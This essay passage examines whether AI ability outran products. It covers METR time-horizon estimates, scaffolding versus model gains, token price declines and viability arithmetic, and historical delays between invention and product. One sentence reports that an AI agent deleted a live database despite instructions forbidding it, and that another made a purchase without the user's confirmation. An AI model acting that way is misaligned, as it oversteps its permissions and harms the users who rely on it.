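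Rabanser and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread despite such faults because a person reviews the work before it takes effect. AutoGPT appealed to people because it could run unattended, so it needed to be more reliable than Copilot, but it was less reliable.

### From minutes to more than a day

Tests from 2023 show how weak the early agents were. WebArena, which appeared that July, has 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of them, and people completed 78%. In the first SWE-bench results, in October, the best model, Claude 2, fixed 2% of 2,294 real software problems when given files retrieved by a search. By January 2025, OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, completed 58% of the WebArena tasks.

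Percentages on different tests are hard to combine, so METR uses a different unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one, which takes a few seconds, the agent picks the file most likely to contain a password. In another, which takes about eight hours, it makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and ran each agent about eight times on each one. They then fitted a curve:

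P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, and *β* sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is its time horizon. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs, and an agent usually finishes several times faster.

In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its estimates with 228 tasks, including more long ones.

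| Model | Released | Original estimate | January 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, updated version | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

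*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next results that November, using a task set that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Because the tasks changed, these horizons can't be compared exactly with GPT-4's, but they appear to have grown several hundredfold since 2023.

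A model's horizon at 50% success is longer than the tasks anyone could safely delegate to it. Kwa and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon fell from about an hour to 15 minutes when they required success 80% of the time. If GPT-4's fell by a similar factor, it could do tasks of only about a minute at that standard, but AutoGPT's users were asking it for market research and business plans, which take much longer.

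The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

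The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or a contractor, since an experienced employee who already knew the project would be faster. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as scarce resources or an unfamiliar situation, and found that each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But performance on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates.

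Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the task length found at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. Faisal reported that the actual lengths were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

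The agents of 2026 still have a large gap between capability and reliability on work that requires judgement, but on well-defined tasks they can do things that were far beyond GPT-4 in any test.

### What changed in the models

One of the biggest changes was how models respond to failure. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and labeled each failure with one main cause.

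| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

In METR's tests, GPT-4's most common fault was looping, which was also AutoGPT's most notorious fault, even though METR used its own scaffold. This is good evidence that much of the looping came from the model. The comparison with o1 is imperfect because o1 had a slightly different scaffold and its failures were on harder tasks.

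Training probably accounts for much of the improvement. In mid-2023 OpenAI began training models to produce tool commands in a fixed format, which GPT-4 had often got wrong in AutoGPT. From late 2024, companies used reinforcement learning on long tasks with checkable results. Rewarding a model only for finished jobs should make it more likely to try something else after an error. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's findings, this kind of training led to the gains in coding and maths but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. That would explain why models still do poorly at designing evaluations.

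Later models could also take in far more text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 200,000 tokens, about 25 times as many as the usual version of GPT-4 in spring 2023, so an agent could keep most of the record of a long job in its context instead of having to search its old notes.

### Three agents that found users

OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025. Given a question, the agent searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes, then writes a report with citations. OpenAI trained a version of its o3 model for this, using reinforcement learning on browsing and reasoning tasks. Deep Research answered 67% of the GAIA questions on the first attempt, compared with 15% for GPT-4 with plugins in 2023.

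Research also suits an imperfect agent. Reading a web page does no damage, and a reader can check the citations. A report with one poor source may still be useful, so errors compound much less than in the simple formula.

Manus, from the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect, followed in March 2025. It gave a model a virtual computer with a browser, a command line and files, and could build a website or screen a batch of CVs. The start-up had no leading model of its own and relied mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its engineers later wrote that a typical task took about 50 tool calls. They had the agent keep rewriting a to-do list so that the goal stayed near the end of the context, and they left failed actions visible so that the model was less likely to repeat them.

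Those techniques addressed AutoGPT's main faults without changing the model's weights. Manus is therefore fairly strong evidence of a product overhang in early 2025, when the model it used had been available for months. The same design would have struggled with the GPT-4 of 2023, because 50 tool calls in an 8,000-token context leave an average of 160 tokens for each call and its result.

Of the three products, Anthropic's Cowork, released in January 2026, is the clearest case of an existing ability that lacked only a suitable product. Customers were already using Claude Code for tasks other than programming, such as organising files and making slides, even though it ran in a terminal. Anthropic put much the same agent in an ordinary window and limited it to folders the user selects. The first version took about a week and a half to build. Investors soon worried about Cowork's effect on software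 companies.

None of this made agents safe to leave unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

### Could better software have rescued GPT-4?

The best way to find out how much of the failure in 2023 was due to the software is to run an old model in a newer scaffold, and the closest thing to such a test comes from the coding benchmark SWE-bench. In April 2024, Princeton researchers published SWE-agent, which gave the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo a set of commands designed for a language model. For example, the model could view about a hundred lines of a file at a time, and the editor rejected changes that contained syntax errors. The model fixed 12.5% of the problems, compared with 1.3% when it was only given retrieved files.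 OpenAI later noted that on an easier subset, GPT-4's scores ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a more elaborate one.

A tenfold improvement without new weights is a large overhang. It was partly an elicitation overhang, since researchers had to work out which commands suit a model. But an agent that fails on more than 70% of fairly easy problems would still have been a poor product. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified with only a simple scaffold, which suggests that a better model removed the need for a lot of engineering, although the two sets of problems differ.

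METR's comparisons also suggest that better models mattered more than the software used to run them. When METR moved to new evaluation software in 2026, it ran several models on the same tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's time horizon had the largest relative change, from 9.2 minutes in the old system to 6.0 in the new one. By comparison, the horizon rose about ninetyfold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

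Both of those systems were fairly basic, though, so results from them may understate what a polished product adds. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent, which METR did not test. METR now lists both among the scaffolds it can choose for an evaluation. A new harness may also help a new model far more than an old one, since a model must be able to use the tools and feedback the harness provides.

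People who saw a product overhang in 2023 were partly right, because AutoGPT was a bad scaffold and GPT-4 could have done more in a good one. But they expected an agent that could run a project, and GPT-4 lacked most of the abilities needed for that. Better software in 2023 would probably have produced a useful assistant for short, checkable jobs.

Nobody seems to have run the decisive test of putting the original GPT-4 in a harness as good as those of 2026. Outsiders no longer can, because OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its API on 23 October 2026. If Fithian is right that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, a harness that helped GPT-4 only a little could have raised its 3.5-minute horizon several times over. Reaching a full day's work would still have required a much better model.

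## When does a falling price turn an ability into a product?

AutoGPT's users paid for every step, including the ones that achieved nothing. Even a model that can do a job may therefore cost too much for anyone to build a product on it. Suppose a successful result is worth *v*, the model succeeds with probability *p*, an attempt costs *c* to run, and checking the result costs *k*. The product is worth using only if

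*p* × *v* > *c* + *k*

If a person would otherwise do the job, *v* can't be more than that person would charge. *k* should include the expected cost of mistakes that the checker misses.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version. It divides the cost of one attempt, *c*, by the success rate, *p*, to get the average cost of a correct answer, and compares that with an expert's fee. It leaves out the cost of checking, *k*, because benchmark answers are checked against an answer key. With checking included, the average cost of a correct answer is (*c* + *k*) / *p*, which must be lower than *v*.

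### One request at two prices

For most of its first two years, the largest version of GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens. At that price, a request with 1,500 tokens of input (a little over two pages) and 100 tokens of output cost 9.6 cents. Muse Ember, a small model that Meta released in November 2026, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The same request costs 0.02 cents on Muse Ember, 1/480 as much.

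The values in this table are invented, and both models get the same success rate so that only the price differs.

| Use | Value of a success | Success rate | Cost of checking | Most the model can cost to run | Viable with GPT-3? | Viable with Muse Ember? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an advertisement | $2 | 1 in 3 | $0.17 | $0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting a customer's email | $0.05 | 90% | None | $0.045 | No | Yes |
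| Labelling two pages of an old archive | $0.002 | 90% | None | $0.0018 | No | Yes |
| Answering a legal question | $100 | 60% | $75 | Below zero | No | No |

Advertising copy was already viable at the 2020 price, which fits Jasper's early success. Sorting email would have become viable in September 2022, when GPT-3's price fell to $20 per million tokens, and labelling the archive would have become viable by April 2024 at the latest. The legal product would lose money even if the model were free. It would become viable if its success rate rose to 80%, or if someone found a cheaper way to check the answers.

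### What a million tokens has cost

OpenAI's first price plans for GPT-3, due to begin in October 2020, were $100 a month for 2 million tokens or $400 a month for 10 million, The Next Web reported. Extra tokens would cost 8 cents per thousand on the smaller plan and 6 cents on the larger. The largest version of GPT-3 still cost 6 cents per thousand tokens in 2022, when OpenAI cut the price by two thirds, according to The Decoder. In March 2023, OpenAI released the ChatGPT API at a tenth of that reduced price, Search Engine Journal reported.

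| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | GPT-3, largest version | $40 to $80, depending on plan and use |
| September 2022 | GPT-3, largest version | $20 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (the ChatGPT API) | $2 |
| April 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | $0.50 input, $1.50 output |
| November 2026 | Muse Ember | $0.10 input, $0.50 output |

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a similar overall fall in price, about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices fell much more slowly within each tier, halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones.

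Most of the fall in price came from new models. GPT-3's own price dropped only threefold in about two years. OpenAI later offered *davinci-002*, a replacement for the GPT-3 base models, at $2, but that was also a different model. So by the fixed-weights test, little of the wait for low prices was product overhang. The clearest exception may be ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that "system-wide optimizations" had cut ChatGPT's cost by 90% since December 2022. Some of that was probably better engineering around much the same model.

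### How fast does the same performance get cheaper?

Comparing GPT-3 with Muse Ember understates the improvement, because Muse Ember is far more capable. Epoch AI therefore measured the price of a fixed level of performance, using API prices and scores on six benchmarks up to February 2025. For each level, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), the researchers went through the models in order of release. They kept each one that reached the level at a lower price than any before it, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

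log *P*(*t*) = *a* − *bt*

If *t* is in years and the logarithm is natural, the price falls by a factor of e^*b* each year. For GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the factor was 40. Across all benchmarks and levels, it ranged from 9 to 900, with a median of 50.

The range is wide partly because the data are thin. The study had only 36 distinct combinations of model and price, and a trend needed just four. The fastest trends all began after January 2024, so they covered about a year at most. Prices also fell unevenly. The cheapest model at GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, $0.13 in May 2024 and $0.12 that December. Developers may also have tuned small models to do well on the benchmarks, in which case a cheap model with GPT-4's score may be less useful than GPT-4.

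Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they use so many tokens that the price per token is misleading. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included them by multiplying the number of tokens used by their price to get the cost of running a whole benchmark. They found that the cost of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attributed their lower estimate to counting tokens, to the later period and to having many more models for each benchmark. The rate still varied a lot. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

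These rates give a rough estimate of how long a product has to wait. If running the model costs *m* times too much and the price falls by a factor of *f* each year, the wait is log *m* / log *f* years. A use that is a hundred times too expensive becomes viable in 1.2 years at Epoch AI's median rate of 50, 2 years at a rate of 10, and 2.9 years at a rate of 5.

### Which products were waiting for a lower price?

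OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free public service before the 90% cost reduction, so price did not prevent the launch. Suppose a user asks ten questions of 50 tokens each and gets ten answers of 200 tokens each. Because the software sends the conversation so far with every question, the model processes 13,750 tokens in total. At the $20 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-3.5 in November 2022, that comes to about 28 cents, or $275,000 for a million such conversations. OpenAI's own costs were presumably lower than its list price, but it evidently chose to bear a large bill. Without the later fall in price, a free service for a much larger public would have been hard to sustain.

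A company that offers a free chatbot also has its own reasons to value each conversation, such as winning future subscribers. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that when Meta launched its Muse Spark 1.1 model in July 2026, people could use it free in Meta's app, while developers paid for the API.

The price at which processing a whole archive becomes a product depends on what the archive is worth. The Next Web's article put 2 million tokens at about 3,000 pages, so a million pages is about 667 million tokens. Processing them with GPT-3 at $60 per million tokens would have cost $40,000, compared with $67 for Muse Ember. A local history society might pay $67 but not $40,000, so price was the obstacle for that customer. A law firm that pays people $30 an hour to read a page a minute would spend $500,000 on the same pages. GPT-3 was cheap enough for the law firm in 2020, but it made too many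 mistakes and could take in only about three pages at once.

Muse Ember has a low price, but it is still inaccurate on harder document work. It scored 22.8% on GDP.pdf, a test of professional work with long documents. People could more plausibly use it to label a million pages than rely on it to analyse them.

Price matters a great deal for running many attempts at once, provided a program can check the results. If the request from the earlier example succeeds only 1% of the time, a correct answer costs an average of $9.60 with GPT-3 and 2 cents with Muse Ember. But if a person spends 17 cents' worth of time checking each attempt, checking adds an average of $17 per correct answer with either model.

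Majority voting needs no checker, but Erol and colleagues found that it offered little or no economic benefit. If a model is right half the time, voting can at most double its success rate, so a vote among ten answers must raise the cost per correct answer. That measure slightly undervalues voting, because it assumes that people can recognise a correct answer. If they can't, a small gain in accuracy may be worth paying for once attempts are cheap. In the email example, raising the success rate from 90% to 95% is worth a quarter of a cent per email. Nine extra answers from Muse Ember cost less than that, while nine from GPT-3 would have cost 86 cents.

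### Cheaper tokens, more expensive jobs

The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a job if the job takes far more tokens than before. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls, about as many as Manus made in a typical task. It starts with 10,000 tokens of context, adds 2,000 after each call, and writes 500 tokens each time. Since it sends the whole context with every call, the model processes nearly 3 million input tokens. That costs about 31 cents with Muse Ember at the full price, about 1,500 times as much as the single request.

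With caching, the provider stores its work on the unchanged part of the context and charges less to reuse it. At Muse Ember's price of $0.004 per million cached input tokens, this job would cost about 3.5 cents.

Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index and reports each model's average cost per task. In its *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, have the same score and the same input and output prices. But Muse Ember costs $0.14 per task and Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.41, because Muse Ember's cached input is 60% cheaper and it writes about a third as many tokens. Cached input made up most of the cost in the agent tests.

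Users can also change the cost by choosing how long a model reasons. In figures from Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 34.3 at its second-highest reasoning setting and 36.2 at its highest, which cost two thirds more per task.

Meta's larger models became more expensive to use in 2026, although the price of a token did not rise. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated in July that Muse Spark 1.1, which then scored 51 on the index, cost about $0.26 per task. By September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored about 61 and cost $0.55 per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026), while Meta still charged $1.25 and $4.25 per million tokens. Muse Wonder, the stronger model that followed in October, costs $6.95 per task on a later version of the index, which is about 50 times as much as Muse Ember for eight more points.

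Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern across the industry. A fixed level of performance became cheaper, while the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending per run. A customer who always wants the best model may therefore pay more over time, while one who needs only last year's performance should pay less. Reaching a given result also takes fewer tokens over time. Epoch AI reported that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million that December.

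Newer agents can cost more per job without being worse value, because they do longer jobs. An agent that costs ten times as much but replaces ten times as many hours of human work is equally good value. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked how much it costs for agents to do the longer tasks in METR's tests. People who have studied the question disagree about whether costs have risen faster than the hours of human work that agents replace.

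For many jobs, checking the model's work already costs far more than running the model. Muse Ember scored 27.2% on FrontierCode, which tests whether a programmer could accept the model's changes to real software. At that rate, it needs an average of 3.7 attempts per success. If each attempt costs $0.14, the average for the whole index, running the model costs about 50 cents per success. But if a programmer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each attempt, the reviews cost $37. Making the model ten times cheaper would save only about 1% of the total, so a better success rate or automatic tests would help much more.

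### When a flat fee stops covering the cost

Agents have also made it harder to sell AI for a fixed monthly fee, because an agent can run all night, while a person can type only so many questions into a chatbot. At the API prices Artificial Analysis used for its figures, $20 would pay for about 140 average tasks with Muse Ember but fewer than three with Muse Wonder.

Several companies changed their coding subscriptions in 2025. In June, GitHub began limiting requests to Copilot's more expensive models and charging for extra ones. The same month, Anysphere replaced the 500 fast requests in Cursor's $20 plan with $20 worth of usage at API prices. Some customers used that up much sooner than they expected, and Anysphere apologised and offered refunds. In August, Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude subscriptions after some customers ran Claude Code almost continuously. Anthropic said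 one person on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model.

The running cost limited how much of the ability these customers could get for a fixed fee. They already had a product and were eager to use it, so the problem was neither a missing product nor slow adoption. Usage-based billing removes that limit for anyone whose work is valuable enough. GitHub's rebuild, for example, had a bill of about $120,000, much less than a year or two of a whole team's salaries. A hobbyist with a $20 budget still has to choose a weaker model or wait for the price to fall.

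## How long did technologies before AI wait for their first usable products?

Economists and historians measured the delay between inventions and products long before language models existed. Their averages range from 8 to 45 years, mostly because the studies measure from and to different events.

A new technology goes through three waits. The first runs from the invention to the first product on sale, the second from that product to take-off, when sales start to rise sharply, and the third from take-off to widespread use. All three were long for the dishwasher. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) dates its invention to 1889 and the first product on the market to 1912. American sales took off in about 1945, according to *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007), and peaked around 1961. Only the 23 years before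 1912 could count as product overhang, because people could buy a dishwasher after that. Businesses had a shorter wait than households, since Josephine Cochrane, the inventor, was selling dishwashers to hotels and restaurants in the 1890s.

### From invention to first sale

*Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (Enos, 1962) comes closest to measuring the first interval. It covers 35 products and processes, from the spinning jenny to nylon. The time from the earliest conception of each one, in roughly its commercial form, to its first sale or commercial use averaged 13.6 years. The average falls to 9 years without three very slow cases: the fluorescent lamp (79 years), the gyro-compass (56) and the mechanical cotton picker (53). The median of the full list is 8 years. Only Freon, a refrigerant that reached the market in a year, took less than three.

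Klein (1977), in *From Invention to Commercialization*, reports a similar result for 20 major chemical innovations, fewer than half of which took under ten years. Both lists rely heavily on the same collection of case histories, so the two results are not independent.

Enos also described some of these waits in his study of nine processes for cracking, which splits the large molecules in heavy oil into the smaller ones in petrol. Eugene Houdry, a French inventor, began research on cracking with a catalyst after the First World War and first made petrol that way in 1927. He looked for money in the early 1930s, and two oil companies backed him. His engineers then had to solve equipment problems before the first commercial plant opened in 1936. Part of the nine-year wait was for finance, but much of it was spent making the process work at scale. Product overhang refers to technology that already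 works, so Enos's intervals overstate the overhang.

Kohli and colleagues used a later starting point for 32 consumer durables, such as refrigerators and video recorders. They counted from the last patent filed before launch to the first year of noticeable sales, usually 1% to 3% of peak sales. The average was 8.3 years and the median was 7. The electric carving knife had no measurable wait, and the dishwasher had the longest. This interval covers parts of the first two waits, because it excludes most of the development work but can include years in which a company was already selling the product to very few people.

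They list several possible causes besides a missing invention. A small company may lack the money to promote its product, and a large one may hold its own back to protect an older line. Factories and shops take time to organise. Customers may be waiting for a lower price, a better version or something else the product needs, as mobile phones needed transmission towers.

### From first sale to widespread use

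The second wait, from first sale to take-off, was often as long as the first. It averaged about 14 years, with a median of 10, across the 30 American markets that Bayus and colleagues list. Compact disc players took two years, while electric blankets took 37. Personal computers went on sale in 1974 and took off in 1982, when sales almost quadrupled to more than 3 million.

Researchers disagree about what ends this second wait. Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, emphasised price and found that many products took off when they cost close to $1,000, $500 or $100. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, argued that sales start low because the first commercial versions are primitive, then rise as new companies enter the market and quality improves. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* gives the example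 of the turbojet engine, whose sales rose while its price was also rising. Bayus and colleagues later found that competition lowers prices, but that rapidly falling prices discourage other companies from entering, which can delay take-off.

The longest averages cover all three waits. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, using data from 166 countries over two centuries. The figure therefore includes decades when people in one country were using a technology that had not yet reached another. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later study of 31 technologies in 139 countries, puts the average lag at 41 years. These averages are useful for studying economic growth, but they are very little help in estimating how long the first product took.

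Bill Buxton, a designer and researcher at Microsoft, popularised a similar figure for computing in *The Long Nose of Innovation* (2008). He argues that most of the work behind a sudden success happens over many years in which few people have heard of the idea. On a graph of a technology's visibility over time, those years form a long, low "nose" before the steep rise. He relied on a report his colleague Butler Lampson presented in 2003, which traced technologies such as relational databases and local networks from their beginnings to the point where each supported a billion-dollar industry. This typically took twenty years, and thirty was not unusual. Buxton concluded that any technology that will matter in the next ten years is already at least ten years old.

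| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enos | First conception of the product | First sale or commercial use | 13.6 years (median 8) |
| Kohli and colleagues | Last patent before launch | Noticeable sales | 8.3 years (median 7) |
| Bayus and colleagues | First sale | Take-off | About 14 years (median 10) |
| Buxton | First form of the idea | Billion-dollar industry | 20 years |
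| Comin and Hobijn | Invention | Arrival in each country | 45 years |

Buxton's figure of 20 years can overstate the wait for a first usable product, because it measures how long an industry takes to reach a billion dollars, and the first product might appear in year three.

### The mouse needed something to point at

Buxton's main example is the computer mouse. Doug Engelbart and William English built the first one in about 1965 at the Stanford Research Institute. Around 1973 Xerox's research centre in California adopted a version for the Alto, an experimental computer with a graphical screen. Buxton believes the first computer sold with a mouse was the PERQ, from 1980. The Xerox Star followed in 1981, and Apple's Macintosh brought the mouse to public attention in 1984. The mouse became ubiquitous only with Windows 95, 30 years after its invention.

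By these dates, the wait for a first product was about 15 years, half of Buxton's total. It may have been much shorter, because the German company Telefunken was offering a mouse with one of its computer terminals in 1968, though hardly anyone noticed.

A mouse has little use on a screen that shows only typed text. For most of this time, it lacked a display that could draw pictures, software with objects to select, and enough memory to run both. The Alto had all of these by 1973, so the design was ready, but each machine cost Xerox more than $10,000 to build. After 1973, the main obstacle was price. The Star went on sale for about $16,600 and the Macintosh for $2,495. Xerox's own caution probably accounts for part of the delay, since it might have sold some Altos to wealthy customers earlier, but a mass-market product was impossible at the Alto's cost.

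### The microprocessor needed a use in the office

The microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on a single chip, had a product immediately because Intel designed the 4004 for a Japanese company's desktop calculator. Intel began selling the chip to other customers in November 1971. Office workers who wanted to do a budget on a small computer had to wait until October 1979, when VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, came out for the Apple II. How long a general-purpose technology waits for a product depends on the use, and GPT-3 likewise quickly became a product for writing advertisements but not for most other work.

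Most of those eight years were spent improving hardware. The 4004 was far too limited to run a spreadsheet. The first personal computers, in the mid-1970s, often came as kits without a keyboard or screen. The Apple II, released in June 1977, had a built-in keyboard and could use a television as its screen. With enough memory, it could have run VisiCalc, which needed 32 kilobytes. But a machine with 48 kilobytes cost $2,638 at launch, twice the price of the basic model, and Apple did not sell a floppy disk drive for it until mid-1978.

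The last part of the wait is unusually close to product overhang. Customers owned machines that could do the job, but no one had recognised the use and written a program for it. Dan Bricklin, a business student, had the idea for VisiCalc in 1978 while thinking about how tedious it was to recalculate figures in his classes. He and Bob Frankston then had to write it. The delay was 28 months counting from the first Apple II and about 15 from the disk drive. VisiCalc cost around $100, and some businesses bought an Apple II just to run it.

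Bayus and colleagues write that people conceived of the personal computer in the 1950s and that it was technologically possible in the 1960s, more than a decade before the first one went on sale in 1974. However, a computer for one person would have been extremely expensive without a microprocessor, so a product was not the only thing missing.

### The touchscreen phone came out too early

A British engineer, E. A. Johnson, described a touchscreen for air traffic control in 1965. Buxton notes in BusinessWeek's *The Mad Dash Toward Touch Technology* that multi-touch, which lets a device follow several fingers at once, dates from the very early 1980s. Apple released the iPhone in 2007. Touchscreen products appeared long before the iPhone, so the wait for the first ones was much shorter than the 25 to 40 years between this early work and Apple's phone.

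IBM showed a touchscreen phone called Simon in 1993, and it went on sale the next year. *Bill Buxton strikes again*, a report of one of Buxton's talks, describes it as remarkably similar to the iPhone, with a row of app icons on its home screen. It had no web browser, because the web was still a research novelty. It cost $899 with a phone contract, and its battery lasted about an hour in use. BellSouth, which sold it, found only about 50,000 buyers.

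The smartphone is a poor example of a long wait for a first product because of the Simon. Its designers saw what a smartphone could be used for and built one, but much of what makes smartphones useful did not exist yet. By 2007, Apple had the web, faster mobile networks, better batteries and far more powerful chips to work with. It also came up with a much better design, with a large screen that responded to light finger movements. Other companies had access to similar parts in the few years before the iPhone, so it is fair to say that the design was late for those years.

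### How reliable are the dates?

To measure each of these waits, someone looked back from a successful product and decided when it was invented. The products that appear in both Enos's list and that of Kohli and colleagues show that this choice can greatly change the length of the wait.

| Product | Enos's dates | Kohli and colleagues' dates |
|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent lamp | 1859 to 1938 (79 years) | 1934 to 1938 (4 years) |
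| Television | 1919 to 1941 (22 years) | 1927 to 1939 (12 years) |
| Radio | 1912 to 1920 (8 years) | 1910 to 1922 (12 years) |

Both dates for the lamp are defensible. A French physicist made gases glow in a tube in 1859, but his apparatus wasn't practical for lighting an office. Enos admitted that his choices were "quite arbitrary". For the first commercial cracking process, he gave two possible inventions, one 24 years before the process was used and the other only three. For another process, he counted from an outside inventor's 1909 patent application, although the oil company bought the patents to protect a process it had already largely developed. That 13-year interval therefore doesn't measure how long the company took to turn the inventor's idea into a product.

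Buxton's ten-year rule has a similar weakness. Almost any successful technology has a precursor at least ten years old, so a historian who looks for one will nearly always find it. The rule gives little help in predicting which of today's old ideas is about to succeed.

A first product may also be too poor to count as usable. Enos found that improvements to a cracking process after its first commercial use were as important as the original innovation. The wait for a smartphone ended with the Simon if we count the first one sold, but lasted until 2007 if we require one that millions of people would want. The later date makes the delay longer but weakens the case for calling it product overhang, since more of the extra time went into improving the technology.

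Most of this evidence leaves out failures. Kohli and colleagues studied only successful products, partly because data on failures are hard to find, and Enos chose his cracking processes for their success. Including inventions that are still waiting for a product, or that never got one, would lengthen the averages. There may be many of them because, as Enos noted, an innovation needs every one of a series of activities to succeed, such as raising money, hiring workers and finding customers. With ten independent activities and a 90% chance of success at each, only about 35% of inventions would reach the market. Nobody knows whether leaving out failures shortens the averages more than early dates such as 1859 lengthen them.

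Missing cases also make it hard to tell whether waits have become shorter. Among the markets that Bayus and colleagues list, those that opened before 1970 took an average of 16 years to take off, while those that opened later took about 6. But a product launched in 1984 that was as slow as the electric blanket would not have taken off until 2021, so a study published in 2007 could not have included it. Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies reached countries faster, but this again mostly concerns what happens after a product exists. Kohli and colleagues found practically no relationship between the year of launch and the time before noticeable sales (a correlation of 0.02). Their sample of 32 household products is small, but it shows no sign that companies had become quicker at getting a finished invention to market.

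## Is the delay between a new model and a product getting shorter?

Google announced its Gemini 4 Neon model on 18 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*), and subscribers to its Pro and Ultra plans got it the same day (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis*). By contrast, the public waited almost 30 months for ChatGPT after OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API. These waits are hard to compare, even though the delay seems to have vanished, because Neon's is counted from an announcement and ChatGPT's from developers' first access. ChatGPT was also a new kind of product, whereas Google added Neon to an app that people already had.

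### When to start the clock

The measured delay for GPT-4 depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022. On 14 March 2023 it announced GPT-4, released it to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and began inviting developers from a waiting list. GeekWire reported that Microsoft confirmed the same day that the preview of its Bing chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4 from the start. Fortune (2023) put that period at five weeks.

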